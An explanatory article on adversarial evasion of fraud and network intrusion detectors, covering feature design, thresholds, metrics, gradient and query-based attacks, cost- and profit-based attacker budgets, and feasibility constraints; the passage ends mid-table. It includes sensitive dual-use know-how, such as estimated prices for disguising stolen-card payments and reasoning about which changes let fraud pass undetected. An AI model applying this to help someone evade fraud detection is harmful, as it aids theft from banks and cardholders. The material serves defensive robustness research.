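# Evasion of fraud and intrusion detectors by attackers with limited budgets

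## What does it mean to evade a fraud or intrusion detector?

Banks and network operators handle more activity than people could inspect, so they rely on classifiers, models that learn from past examples to separate malicious activity from legitimate activity. A fraud detector scores payments, and a network intrusion detector scores traffic. An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that a detector already in use classifies it as legitimate. The attacker alters only the payment or traffic, not the model or its training data. These alterations take money or effort, or make the attack less effective, and the attacker's budget is the limit on these losses.

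### From payments and packets to rows of numbers

A classifier works on a row of numbers, called features, so someone has to decide how to turn a payment into such a row. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation*, a section of an online textbook that uses simulated card data, starts from a raw record in which customer 596 paid 57.16 at terminal 3156 at 00:00:31 on 1 April 2018. The amount can go into the row unchanged, but the terminal number can't, because a model would treat terminal 3548 as "larger" than terminal 1983 even though the order of terminal numbers has no meaning.

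The handbook therefore replaces the date with two flags, one for weekends and one for night hours, and both equal 1 for this payment, made in the early hours of a Sunday. It replaces the customer number with six aggregates, which give the number of purchases the customer made over the last 1, 7 and 30 days and the average amount over each period. Customer 0 in the same data spent 123.59, 77.34 and 46.51 on the first day, so the row for the third purchase has an amount of 46.51 and a one-day average of 82.48. Six more features replace the terminal number, giving the number of payments at that terminal and the share that were fraudulent over three time windows. These windows end a week before the payment because a bank learns of a fraud only after an investigation or a complaint. Together with the amount, these features describe each payment in 15 numbers.

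A thief with a stolen card chooses the amount and time of a payment, but the 30-day average mostly reflects what the cardholder did before the theft, and the terminal's risk score reflects other people's payments. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) identifies this dependence on an account's past as one of the limits on a fraudster's options.

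Intrusion detectors need a similar step. Software groups the packets that two machines exchange in one connection into a flow, then computes a record that includes the flow's duration, the bytes and packets sent in each direction, and the time between packets. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a popular public benchmark of labelled traffic. It kept 82 numeric features per flow after dropping addresses, ports and timestamps, which could have revealed the labels.

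Researchers call the table of such rows the feature space and the real payments or packets behind it the problem space. In many experiments, researchers edit a row directly. A real attacker has to send payments or packets that produce the edited row, which is harder and sometimes impossible.

### The models in use

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows the weights can see which feature to change and in which direction.

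A decision tree applies a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is above 200, and gives every input that ends in the same leaf the same score. A random forest averages the scores of many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Gradient-boosted trees, of which XGBoost is the best-known implementation, are trained in sequence, each to correct the errors that remain. Zaro describes both kinds of tree ensemble as still the strongest and most widely used option on flow features. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony likewise describe boosted trees as common where the data are tabular and one class is rare.

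Neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function, so small changes to the input usually produce small changes in the score. Zaro tested two designs: a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the row, and a transformer, which treats each feature as a token and learns how the features relate to one another.

All of these need labelled attacks to learn from, but benign-only anomaly detectors don't. An isolation forest cuts the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to points that end up alone after few cuts. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a row to fewer numbers and rebuilds it. After training on legitimate traffic alone, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar traffic badly, and the size of the error is the anomaly score.

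### Scores, thresholds and alerts

Whatever the model, it outputs a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which an input counts as suspicious. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* classifies a transaction x as fraudulent if its fraud probability p(x) is greater than a threshold t. The choice of t determines both the detection rate, or recall, which is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

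In practice, teams set the threshold according to how many alerts their investigators can check. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* gives the example of a team that can check 100 alerts a day. On the first test day, 26 of the day's 55 frauds were among the 100 transactions that a small decision tree scored highest. Real systems process hundreds of thousands to millions of transactions a day, and according to the handbook's *Threshold-free metrics*, investigators can check closer to 0.1% of them than 1%.

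For intrusion detection, Zaro set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the model's scores on benign validation traffic, so that about 1% of legitimate flows would raise an alert. But when Zaro trained three models on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic, their false-positive rates were between 1.4% and 1.6%.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure of evasion because attacks are rare. If 200 of 100,000 transactions are fraudulent, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 180 frauds and wrongly flags 998 of the 99,800 legitimate payments. If evasion halves the number of frauds caught to 90, accuracy falls only from 98.98% to 98.89%. The 0.2% fraud rate in this example is close to that of the public credit-card dataset used in *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, which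 has 492 frauds in 284,807 transactions, or 0.172%.

| | Frauds caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are fraud | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | none raised | 99.80% |
| Detector, no evasion | 180 | 998 | 15.3% | 98.98% |
| Detector, evasion halves the catch | 90 | 998 | 8.3% | 98.89% |

A policy of flagging nothing would have the best accuracy. Accuracy also barely reflects the evasion, dropping by 0.09 percentage points while the number of missed frauds rises from 20 to 110. The investigators' workload changes little, from 1,178 alerts to 1,088, but precision, the share of alerts that are fraud, falls from about 15% to about 8%. If a team can check only 0.1% of transactions, this detector raises more than ten times as many alerts as the team could handle, even before the attack. The bank would then need a stricter threshold and would catch fewer than 180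 frauds.

To compare models without committing to one threshold, researchers often report PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. The handbook computes it as average precision:

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the n-th threshold. Take ten transactions, two of them fraudulent, with fraud scores of 0.9 and 0.35, and let two legitimate payments score 0.45 and 0.4 while the rest score lower. The detector reaches the first fraud at precision 1, and the second at precision 0.5 because two false alarms come before it. The average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A detector that guesses at random gets a PR-AUC equal to the share of frauds, which would be 0.002 in the example of 100,000 transactions.

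An older summary is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. Random guessing always gets an area of 0.5. Most of the curve covers false-positive rates that no bank could tolerate, so ROC area can rank detectors in the opposite order from average precision. On the handbook's simulated data, a decision tree of unlimited depth has a higher ROC area than a tree of depth two (0.788 to 0.763) but a lower average precision (0.309 to 0.496). PR-AUC is better for rare fraud, but it also averages over thresholds, while an attacker only has to get past the one in use. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate therefore measures evasion more directly.

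### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks first by when they happen. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, or tampers with the model itself, during training so that the finished detector misbehaves. Evasion happens after deployment, when the model is fixed and the attacker can change only its inputs.

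Lunghi and colleagues consider evasion a more pressing threat to fraud detectors than poisoning. Outsiders generally cannot reach a bank's training set, and even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to inject enough transactions to shift a model trained on a payment system's enormous volume. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, make a similar point about intrusion detectors, which organisations commonly develop in secure environments with carefully checked data. Both arguments suggest that poisoning is unlikely, not that it is impossible, and they are weakest for an organisation that trains on data from third parties.

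The usual measure of an evasion attack is its attack success rate, the share of correctly flagged malicious inputs that the attacker can modify to escape detection within the budget. It excludes frauds that the detector would have missed without the attack. The detection rate under attack is therefore the original detection rate times one minus the attack success rate. In the example above, a success rate of 50% lowers the detection rate from 90% to 45%, which corresponds to the 90 frauds in the last row of the table.

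How much an attack achieves depends on what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). The definition also covers attackers who know which defence is in place. Few real fraudsters know this much, but the case is worth studying because it shows how badly a detector could do against the worst possible opponent.

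A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. If the outputs include the model's score, the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the input is still flagged. If the outputs are only final decisions, such as "approved" or "declined", the attacker learns much less from each attempt. Testing a fraud detector also uses up resources, because the attacker needs compromised cards and, as Lunghi and colleagues note, the bank may block some of them during testing.

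A grey-box attacker falls between these two. They might know the model's architecture but not its learned weights, or they might have data similar to the training data and know which features the model uses. Vassilev and colleagues single out knowledge of the features as relevant to finance and cybersecurity, because detectors in those fields compute features before they classify. A grey-box attacker can train a surrogate model to stand in for the real detector and plan changes against it. Those changes often work on the real detector too, because models that learn the same task tend to draw similar boundaries.

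Some evidence suggests that real attackers use simpler methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not run any optimisation. Laboratory success rates are best read as measurements of how often attackers could evade a detector, since ordinary fraudsters may never come near those rates.

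### Gradient attacks, and why trees give them nothing to follow

Many of those laboratory methods come from work on neural networks and use the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes when each feature changes slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It changes the input x to x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where the loss L(x, y) measures how far the model's answer for x is from the true label y. Every feature moves by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step, it projects the input back into the allowed range by moving it to the nearest point within the budget. PGD usually finds stronger attacks than FGSM because the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide once the input has moved.

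The gradient of a decision tree's score doesn't show an attacker which way to change an input. If a tree splits on whether the amount is above 200, then 150, 151 and 199 all get the same score. The score is flat except at the split, where it jumps, so the gradient is either zero or undefined. The same holds for a forest or a boosted ensemble of trees, whose score is a sum of such steps.

An attacker who can't compute gradients directly on a tree ensemble can still evade it in other ways. With access to the detector's score, the attacker can try changes one at a time and keep those that lower it. Zaro ran such a search, and also computed FGSM and PGD attacks on a separate neural network and passed the altered flows to the tree ensembles. If a tree ensemble has been tested only against a gradient attack, doing well is therefore weak evidence that it is robust.

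### How the setting differs from images

Most of these attacks began in image recognition. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, starts from that field's definition of an adversarial example: an input x′ that the model misclassifies and that lies within a small distance ε of the original x. This definition works well for photographs because pixels all share one scale, an attacker can change each of them independently, and a person will not notice a small change.

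A row in a table may mix an amount, a count, a yes-or-no flag and a category, and a distance that adds them together has no obvious meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field but makes it a different application. Fields also depend on one another, and a row that breaks the rules of its domain describes a payment or network flow that could not occur.

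Invisibility to people also matters less than it does for images, because nobody looks at a network flow the way they look at a picture, and most payments never reach a human reviewer. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) counts an attack on a fraud detector as imperceptible if it passes the check unnoticed, and penalises changes to the fields that investigators most often inspect. A large change to a field that nobody reads can be safer for the fraudster than a small change to the payment amount.

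The rarity of fraud affects the attacks as well as the metrics. Image attacks typically stop once the model favours the wrong class, which with two classes means the score has crossed 0.5. Fraud models give nearly every transaction a low score because nearly all their training data was legitimate, so banks set thresholds far below 0.5. When Cartella and colleagues first ran standard attack software on a fraud model, it stopped at transactions that scored below 0.5 but that the detector would still have flagged. Results improved once they gave the software the real threshold. An evaluation that leaves the threshold at 0.5 makes the detector look safer than it is.

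Finally, attackers cannot change some fields. Cartella and colleagues mention the discount rate on an online purchase, which the shop's system sets, and the amount a loan applicant has previously borrowed. In network traffic, attackers control what their own machines send and when, but not how the victim's server replies. Zaro applied this rule and counted 42 of the 82 flow features as mutable, meaning the attacker can change them, and held the rest fixed.

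## How is the attacker's budget defined?

A list of mutable features shows which features an attacker can change, and the budget limits how many changes the attacker can make and how large they can be. Researchers define this limit in several ways, and a fraudulent payment that seems hard to disguise under one budget can be easy to disguise under another.

An invented detector with three yes-or-no features illustrates the differences. It adds 0.40 to a payment's score if the card type was common in past frauds, 0.30 if the email domain was, and 0.25 if the device was. It flags any payment that scores above 0.5. A thief's payment has all three features and scores 0.95. Switching card type would cost the thief $30, switching email domain $1, and switching device $20.

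The attacker needs at least two changes to get the payment through, because even without the card's 0.40 it scores 0.55. Any two will work. The cheapest pair is the email domain and the device, which costs $21 and lowers the score to 0.40.

### Counting the changes

The simplest budget limits the number of features that change. Researchers call this count the L0 distance:

‖x′ − x‖₀ = the number of features i for which x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ

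The thief fails if limited to changing one feature but can succeed by changing any two. This limit counts the $21 pair the same as the card and the device, which together cost $50. It also ignores the size of a change, so adding one dollar to a payment uses as much of the budget as adding a thousand.

The result also depends on how the table represents the payment. Many models use one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value of a category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. Switching from one card type to another then changes two columns, although the thief has done only one thing. One extra purchase on a stolen card likewise changes several of the counts and averages in the Fraud Detection Handbook's feature table. A limit on the number of changed columns is therefore only a rough limit on what the attacker does.

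### Limiting the largest change

The budget that came over from image research is the L-infinity distance, which looks only at the feature that moves furthest:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

An L-infinity limit of ε caps the change to each feature but not the number of features changed, so an attacker with 42 mutable features can change all 42 by the full ε.

Zaro used this budget for network flows, after putting the features on a logarithmic scale and dividing each by its standard deviation, so ε represents a proportional change. In the original units, a step of ε multiplies 1 + |x| by exp(εσ), where σ is the feature's standard deviation on the log scale. At ε = 0.2, the median factor across the mutable features is 1.9, and a quarter of the features have a factor above 2.8. With the median factor, a feature with a value of 1,000 could rise to about 1,900 or fall to about 530. At ε = 0.5,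 the median factor is 5.

Zaro considers budgets up to 0.2 plausible for an attacker who controls their own sending rate and packet sizes, and uses 0.5 only as a stress test. This is reasonable for a single feature, but it is harder to say whether an attacker could nearly double dozens of features at once and still carry out the attack.

Fraud research uses the same kind of limit. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) set ε to 0.1 after rescaling in *FraudBench*, a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models. For a numeric field, that is a tenth of a standard deviation. They describe this as a stress test, not a full model of what an attack costs, and call for budgets based on money and profit. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) describes attackers who can manipulate a small subset of features, but sets an L-infinity limit of 0.05, which restricts the size of each change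 and not the number of features changed. Restricting the number requires a separate rule about which features are mutable.

The problem is worse for categorical features. Each feature in the invented detector is either 1 or 0, so an ε below 1 rules out every switch, while an ε of 1 lets the attacker switch all three and bring the score down to 0. No value of ε limits the attacker to one or two switches. If card type is one-hot encoded, a limit of 0.1 would allow a card that is nine-tenths Visa and one-tenth Mastercard, which cannot exist, but would not allow a change from Visa to Mastercard.

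### Pricing each change

Using a single ε also means assuming that all features are equally hard to change and that raising a value is as hard as lowering it. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) rejects both assumptions. For example, removing a digital signature from a malicious program is much easier than adding one from Microsoft.

Their first remedy is to give each feature its own interval, [xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ], which extends further in directions where change costs the attacker less. In a case study of spam links on Twitter, one feature was the number of continents that a chain of redirects passes through. They rated the cost of increasing it as negligible and the cost of decreasing it as medium. The ratings include lost income and unwanted attention as well as purchases. A website that secretly mines cryptocurrency earns nothing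 if it removes the mining code, and a spammer who sends more tweets than 99% of users attracts attention.

Intervals still allow the attacker to push every feature to its limit at no extra charge. To measure total effort, Chen and colleagues add up the changes at a price per unit:

c(x, x′) = Σⱼ [ wⱼ⁺ · max(x′ⱼ − xⱼ, 0) + wⱼ⁻ · max(xⱼ − x′ⱼ, 0) ]

Here wⱼ⁺ is the price of raising feature j by one unit, and wⱼ⁻ is the price of lowering it by one unit. If raising a feature costs $1 per unit and lowering it costs $4, then raising it by three units costs $3 and lowering it by three units costs $12. They set these prices in inverse proportion to the intervals, so a feature that may move twice as far costs half as much per unit. The budget limits this sum, so money spent on one feature can't be spent on another.

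### The older idea of a cost budget

Researchers in this field modelled attackers' costs well before image research made distance a popular measure. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Changing feature i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ costs the adversary Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ), and the total cost of changing x to x′, W(x, x′), is the sum over the features. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that evades the classifier, which they call the "minimum cost camouflage", and makes those changes only if they cost less than the utility gained by evading it.

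In experiments on spam filtering, a message that got past the filter was worth 20 units to the spammer, so the budget for altering each message was 20 units. The experiments compared three cost models. In the first, each added word used 1 unit, which allowed up to 20 words. In the second, each added character used 0.1 units, which allowed up to 200 characters. In the third, each replacement of a word with a synonym used 1 unit. On a collection with 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94 when the messages were unaltered. It missed all 481 under the per-word model, 477 under the per-character model, and 408 under the synonym model. The budget was the same each time, so the differences come from the changes it allowed. These are worst cases, because the simulated spammer knew the filter completely.

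Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and studied an attacker who has to learn about the filter by testing it. They used a linear cost:

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would most like to send, and aᵢ is the price of moving feature i away from it. The price here is lost effectiveness. Deleting the product's name from an advertisement would do more damage than deleting most other words. Lowd and Meek make the same point about credit-card fraud, where forgoing certain purchases may lower the risk of detection but also reduces the fraudster's reward. If every aᵢ equals 1 and the features are yes-or-no, the cost is simply the number of changes, so the L0 budget is the special case in which everything has the same price.

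### Cost in place of similarity

After researchers discovered adversarial images, they largely replaced cost models with distances. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue that this was a mistake for tabular data. They imagine a fraudster who sends a $200 payment from an Android phone. It isn't clear whether a change to $201 would be "imperceptible", and the word means even less for a switch to an iPhone. They also doubt that imperceptibility is relevant, since raising the payment from $200 to $2,000 is an obvious change but the attack still succeeds if the payment goes through.

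What can be said about the switch to an iPhone is that it takes some money or effort, and this affects whether anyone will do it. Kireev and colleagues therefore replace the distance limit with a cost limit. The attacker looks for an input x′, among those that are feasible, that the detector passes and for which

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

The cost-bounded objective limits the total cost of the attacker's changes, as measured by a function c. This function must be zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise, but it needn't resemble a distance. It can be in dollars and apply to categorical as well as numerical features, and a change and its reverse can have different costs. In the experiments that used this objective, the total is the sum of a separate cost for each feature.

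The costs don't have to rise at a steady rate either. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who improves a credit score by paying to share the credit of someone with a perfect record. In their simplified model, each such arrangement costs $10,000 and halves the distance to the maximum score of 1:

c(x, x′) = 10,000 · log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

Going from 0.50 to 0.75 then costs the same as going from 0.90 to 0.95. A fixed price per unit would make the first improvement five times as expensive as the second.

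Kireev and colleagues drop the usual requirement that a changed input keep its true class. Dyrmishi and colleagues list the preservation of meaning among the practical requirements for an attack, though the switch to "unemployed" in their loan example doesn't meet it. The disagreement matters more for credit than for stolen cards, where the payment is fraudulent whichever device the thief uses. A loan applicant who spends money on a genuine improvement may become more likely to repay, and a model that then approves the loan hasn't made an error. A cost budget alone doesn't distinguish this case from deception.

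### A separate budget for each payment

A fixed ε still gives a $15 fraud and a $2,000 fraud the same budget, though no sensible thief would spend the same on both. Kireev and colleagues define the attacker's utility as the gain g(x) from a successful attack minus its cost, and require it to reach a minimum profit τ:

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

This is the utility-bounded objective. If the changes don't affect the gain, the condition can be rearranged as

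c(x, x′) ≤ ε(x), where ε(x) = g(x) − τ

so each input has its own cost budget. For a payment, the gain could be the amount. The rearrangement fails if the thief changes the amount itself, because g then changes along with the cost.

The invented payment shows how much the choice of budget matters. The gains in the last two rows are two possible values of the payment, and the thief is willing to break even (τ = 0).

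| Budget | What the thief can afford | Lowest score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Any single change | 0.55 | Flagged |
| Two features | Any pair | 0.25 | Passes |
| L-infinity below 1 | No switch | 0.95 | Flagged |
| L-infinity of 1 | All three switches | 0 | Passes |
| $25 | Email and device | 0.40 | Passes |
| Gain of $15 | Email only | 0.65 | Flagged |
| Gain of $200 | All three switches | 0 | Passes |

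For the $200 payment, the thief would choose the $21 pair and keep $179. A thief who insisted on a profit of at least $180 would have a budget of $20 and would fail.

The flat $25 budget can lead the bank to overestimate or underestimate its risk. It counts the $15 payment as evadable, although the disguise would cost more than the payment is worth. If the bank makes its device check harder to fool, so that another device costs $80, the cheapest pair becomes the card and the email domain, at $31. The flat budget would then count the payment as safe, but a thief with $200 to gain would still make $169.

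### Estimating what attackers pay

All of this depends on prices that a fraudster has to know to make a profit, but that the bank has to estimate from expertise and whatever it can learn about criminal markets. For the public IEEE-CIS dataset of online payments, Kireev and colleagues put the cost of a different card type at $20, an email domain at $0.20 and a device type at $0.10. They took the card price from illicit marketplaces and based the other two on rough assumptions about effort. With these prices in place of the invented ones, the cheapest pair would cost $0.30 instead of $21, and even the $15 payment would be worth disguising.

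Kireev and colleagues point out that the bank needs only a lower bound on prices, not the exact values. If every disguise costs at least as much as the bank assumes, any disguise the attacker can afford is also within the budget at the assumed prices. A detector that withstands every disguise within the budget at those prices will therefore withstand every disguise the attacker can afford. By the same reasoning, the bank needs an upper bound on the attacker's gain for the utility-bounded objective, because a larger gain means a larger budget.

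Adding up separate prices may not give a safe lower bound, because it assumes that the attacker buys each change separately. For simplicity, Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another. If a thief could get a new email address and a new device together for $10, the sum of their separate prices, $21, would be too high, even though each price was right. The bank would then wrongly conclude that the $15 payment wasn't worth disguising. Very low estimates avoid this error but make almost every payment look evadable, so the bank learns little about where the real risk lies.

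Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that the defender must estimate the attacker's aims, costs and budget, as well as the value of each success. A distance budget doesn't avoid this difficulty, since someone still has to choose its limit, ε. With prices, the bank can at least investigate them and correct its estimates.

### Limiting the number of attempts

An attacker spends money on the final disguise, but unless they know the detector, they also have to search for a disguise that works. The number of attempts can be a separate budget.

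Lowd and Meek asked whether an attacker could find a disguise that needs few changes, using a number of queries that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. A number of queries that meets this standard can still be enormous. Against a filter trained on Hotmail messages, their attacker needed a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 queries when choosing from a dictionary of 23,000 words. With a list of only the 1,000 most common words, the median number of queries fell to 25,000, but the median number of word changes rose to 34. These medians exclude the 16% of runs against this filter in which the attacker never found a starting point for the search.

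A spammer with a test account might be able to query a detector thousands of times, but a card thief usually couldn't. The obstacles that Dyrmishi and colleagues list include rate limits, slow responses and detection of the probing. Lunghi and colleagues note that the bank may also block the cards a fraudster uses for testing. Kireev and colleagues simulate an attacker who can query the detector freely, and their search takes thousands of evaluations. Their dollar budget covers only the changes in the final transaction, so it can understate what an attack would cost.

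One way to correct this is to count the cost of failed attempts. If each declined attempt costs the thief q dollars and there are n of them, the condition becomes c(x, x′) + q · n ≤ ε. A thief who didn't know the invented detector's weights could change all three features for $51 and pass on the first attempt. Looking for a cheaper option by trying the three single changes first would mean three declines. If each decline cost the thief a $20 card, the search would add $60 to the cost of whichever pair came next, so changing all three features at the start would have been cheaper.

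### Minimal evasion cost and the survival curve

A test at a single budget gives a yes or no for each input. A more informative measure is the lowest budget at which the answer becomes yes. Lowd and Meek call it the minimal adversarial cost, and the more recent name is minimal evasion cost, or MEC:

MEC(x) = min { c(x, x′) : x′ is feasible and the detector passes it }

For the invented payment it is $21. If no feasible change works, the MEC is infinite. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, use the measure with costs that stand for time and effort instead of money, and give an infinite price to changes that a short-lived phishing campaign could never complete. They summarise a whole detector with a survival curve:

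S(B) = Pr(MEC(x) > B), over the malicious inputs that the detector flags without an attack

S(B) is the share of detected inputs that an attacker with budget B cannot get past the detector. The attack success rate at that budget is 1 − S(B), provided that the attacker finds the disguise that uses the least budget for each input.

Suppose the bank has flagged four frauds, the first of which is the invented payment at its $15 value.

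| Gain | Minimal evasion cost | Evades with a flat $25 budget | Evades if the thief must break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $21 | Yes | No |
| $40 | $5 | Yes | Yes |
| $200 | $60 | No | Yes |
| $500 | Infinite | No | No |

The survival curve S(B) starts at 1 and drops to 0.75 at $5, to 0.50 at $21 and to 0.25 at $60. It stays at 0.25 however much more the attacker spends, because the last payment has no feasible disguise. At a budget of $25, S(B) is 0.50, so two of the four payments get through.

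Attackers who must break even also get two payments through, but a different two. The money at risk is $55 under the flat budget and $240 under the profit-based one. A survival curve can't show this difference because it applies one budget to every input and counts small and large frauds equally. For a bank concerned with losses, it helps to compare each payment's MEC with its gain and to report the money at risk next to the success rate.

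Allagan and colleagues calculate the median MEC only over inputs that an attacker can disguise well enough to evade detection. For the four payments that median is $21, which makes the detector look weaker than it is because it excludes the one payment that cannot evade detection. An incomplete search can have the opposite effect. If it misses the cheapest disguise, it overstates the MEC, and the survival curve then makes the detector look stronger than it is.

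## Which changes can an attacker actually make?

The minimal evasion cost covers only feasible changes, so a bank has to decide which changes are feasible before calculating it. Three limits determine feasibility. Domain rules exclude rows that contradict themselves, such as a flow whose shortest gap between packets is longer than its longest gap. Capability excludes changes to fields that the attacker can't influence, such as a borrower's record at a credit bureau. Realisability excludes rows that no real payment or sequence of packets would produce, even if each value looks possible on its own. Researchers often enforce one of these limits and ignore the others, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

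### Rules that a valid row must obey

Some domain rules are arithmetic. On a loan with fixed monthly payments, the instalment follows from the amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the term of t months:

instalment = A · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

For $10,000 borrowed over 36 months at 1% a month, this gives a monthly instalment of $332.14. An attack that edits each column independently might lower the amount to $9,000 and leave the instalment at $332.14. The correct instalment would then be $298.93, so a simple check could reject the row before the model scored it.

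Other rules compare fields or restrict their values. A borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts, and a payment has exactly one card type. In network traffic, the mean gap between packets must lie between the minimum and maximum gaps. Only flows that use TCP, the protocol for reliable connections, can have TCP flags.

A row can obey all these rules and still be useless to the attacker. Vitorino, Praça and Maia illustrate this with Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. In their example, the original flow sends packets 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that is silent for more than 30 seconds. A modified flow with gaps of 22 to 28 seconds still keeps the connection open. A flow with gaps of 18 to 32 seconds is possible, but the server closes the connection during the 32-second gap. A flow with a minimum gap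 of 26 seconds and a maximum of 24 can't exist.

All three modified rows might fool a detector. If they do, a researcher who counts only the detector's mistakes would record three successes, even though the attacker has only one working attack. *PLAA* (2026), a paper on packet-level attacks, therefore puts following protocol rules ahead of resembling the original traffic.

### What the attacker can influence

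The features an attacker can change depend on who the attacker is. Zeng and colleagues assume that a borrower can influence the loan amount, term, purpose and stated income, but not credit-bureau records or the lender's internal scores. They encode this in a capability mask, a list with a 1 for each mutable feature and a 0 for each fixed one. Their program multiplies every proposed change by the mask, so fixed features stay the same. If a categorical feature such as loan purpose is mutable, so are all the columns that encode it.

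A mask is harder to draw up for network traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), like Zaro, treats the number, size and timing of the victim's replies as outside the attacker's control. By contrast, *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows changes to the packet and byte totals in both directions, on the grounds that attackers can split or pad packets, send extra traffic and adjust their timing.

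Those actions mostly affect the attacker's own packets. An attacker may be able to prompt a longer reply by requesting more data, but this doesn't let them set the reply's exact length. An attacker who controls both ends of the connection, as when an infected office computer contacts a server that the attacker runs, also controls the replies. No single mask therefore suits all malicious traffic, because one that suits a scan of somebody else's server would underestimate what a botnet can change.

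Some features fall between mutable and fixed. Zaro counted flow-level size and rate aggregates among the 42 mutable features. These aggregates can combine the attacker's packets with the victim's, so the attacker can change them but not necessarily set them to any chosen value.

### From a row back to real traffic

An attacker may be unable to produce a row even if it is valid and changes only mutable features. Software computes the row from packets, and there is usually no clear way to work back from a row to packets that would produce it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2019) studies this gap between feature space and problem space.

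Suppose a host sends four packets one second apart. The flow lasts 3 seconds, and its mean and maximum gaps are both 1 second. To raise the maximum gap to 4 seconds, the attacker delays the last packet by 3 seconds. This also raises the mean gap to 2 seconds, doubles the duration to 6 seconds, and halves the packet rate. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products side-effect features. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that these changes can raise or lower the detector's score, so a delay that looked helpful in the table may make the real flow more suspicious.

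Changing payments has side effects too. A thief who splits a $200 purchase into four of $50 lowers the amount in each row but adds four purchases instead of one to the customer's one-day count.

Pierazzi and colleagues describe four kinds of constraint on an attack in the problem space. The attacker can make only changes that are possible on the real object. The altered object must still do what the attacker wants, which the Slowloris flow with a 32-second gap failed to do. The changes must survive preprocessing, the steps that clean and convert data before it reaches the model. The altered object must also look plausible to anyone who inspects it.

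Preprocessing can weaken an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that one family of altered traffic became less effective after the researchers saved it as packet captures and read it back in. An experiment that passes altered data straight to the model would not measure this loss.

There are two main ways to search for a workable attack. A gradient-driven search starts with the feature changes that would lower the score most and looks for real modifications that come close to them. A problem-driven search starts with modifications the attacker can make and keeps the ones that help. The problem-driven search accounts for side effects automatically, because each trial produces a complete row.

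*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on industrial networks, concludes from Pierazzi and colleagues' work that success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve. Correcting for this by discarding the impossible rows after an attack can produce a figure that is far too low.

### FraudBench: when to enforce the limits

FraudBench, the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, measures how much the timing of these checks matters. It uses four public datasets with very different rules.

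| Dataset | Records | Columns after encoding | Share of fraud or default | Domain rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 284,807 | 30 | 0.17% | None, because the fields are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 590,540 | 537 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 188 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, inequalities, valid loan terms |
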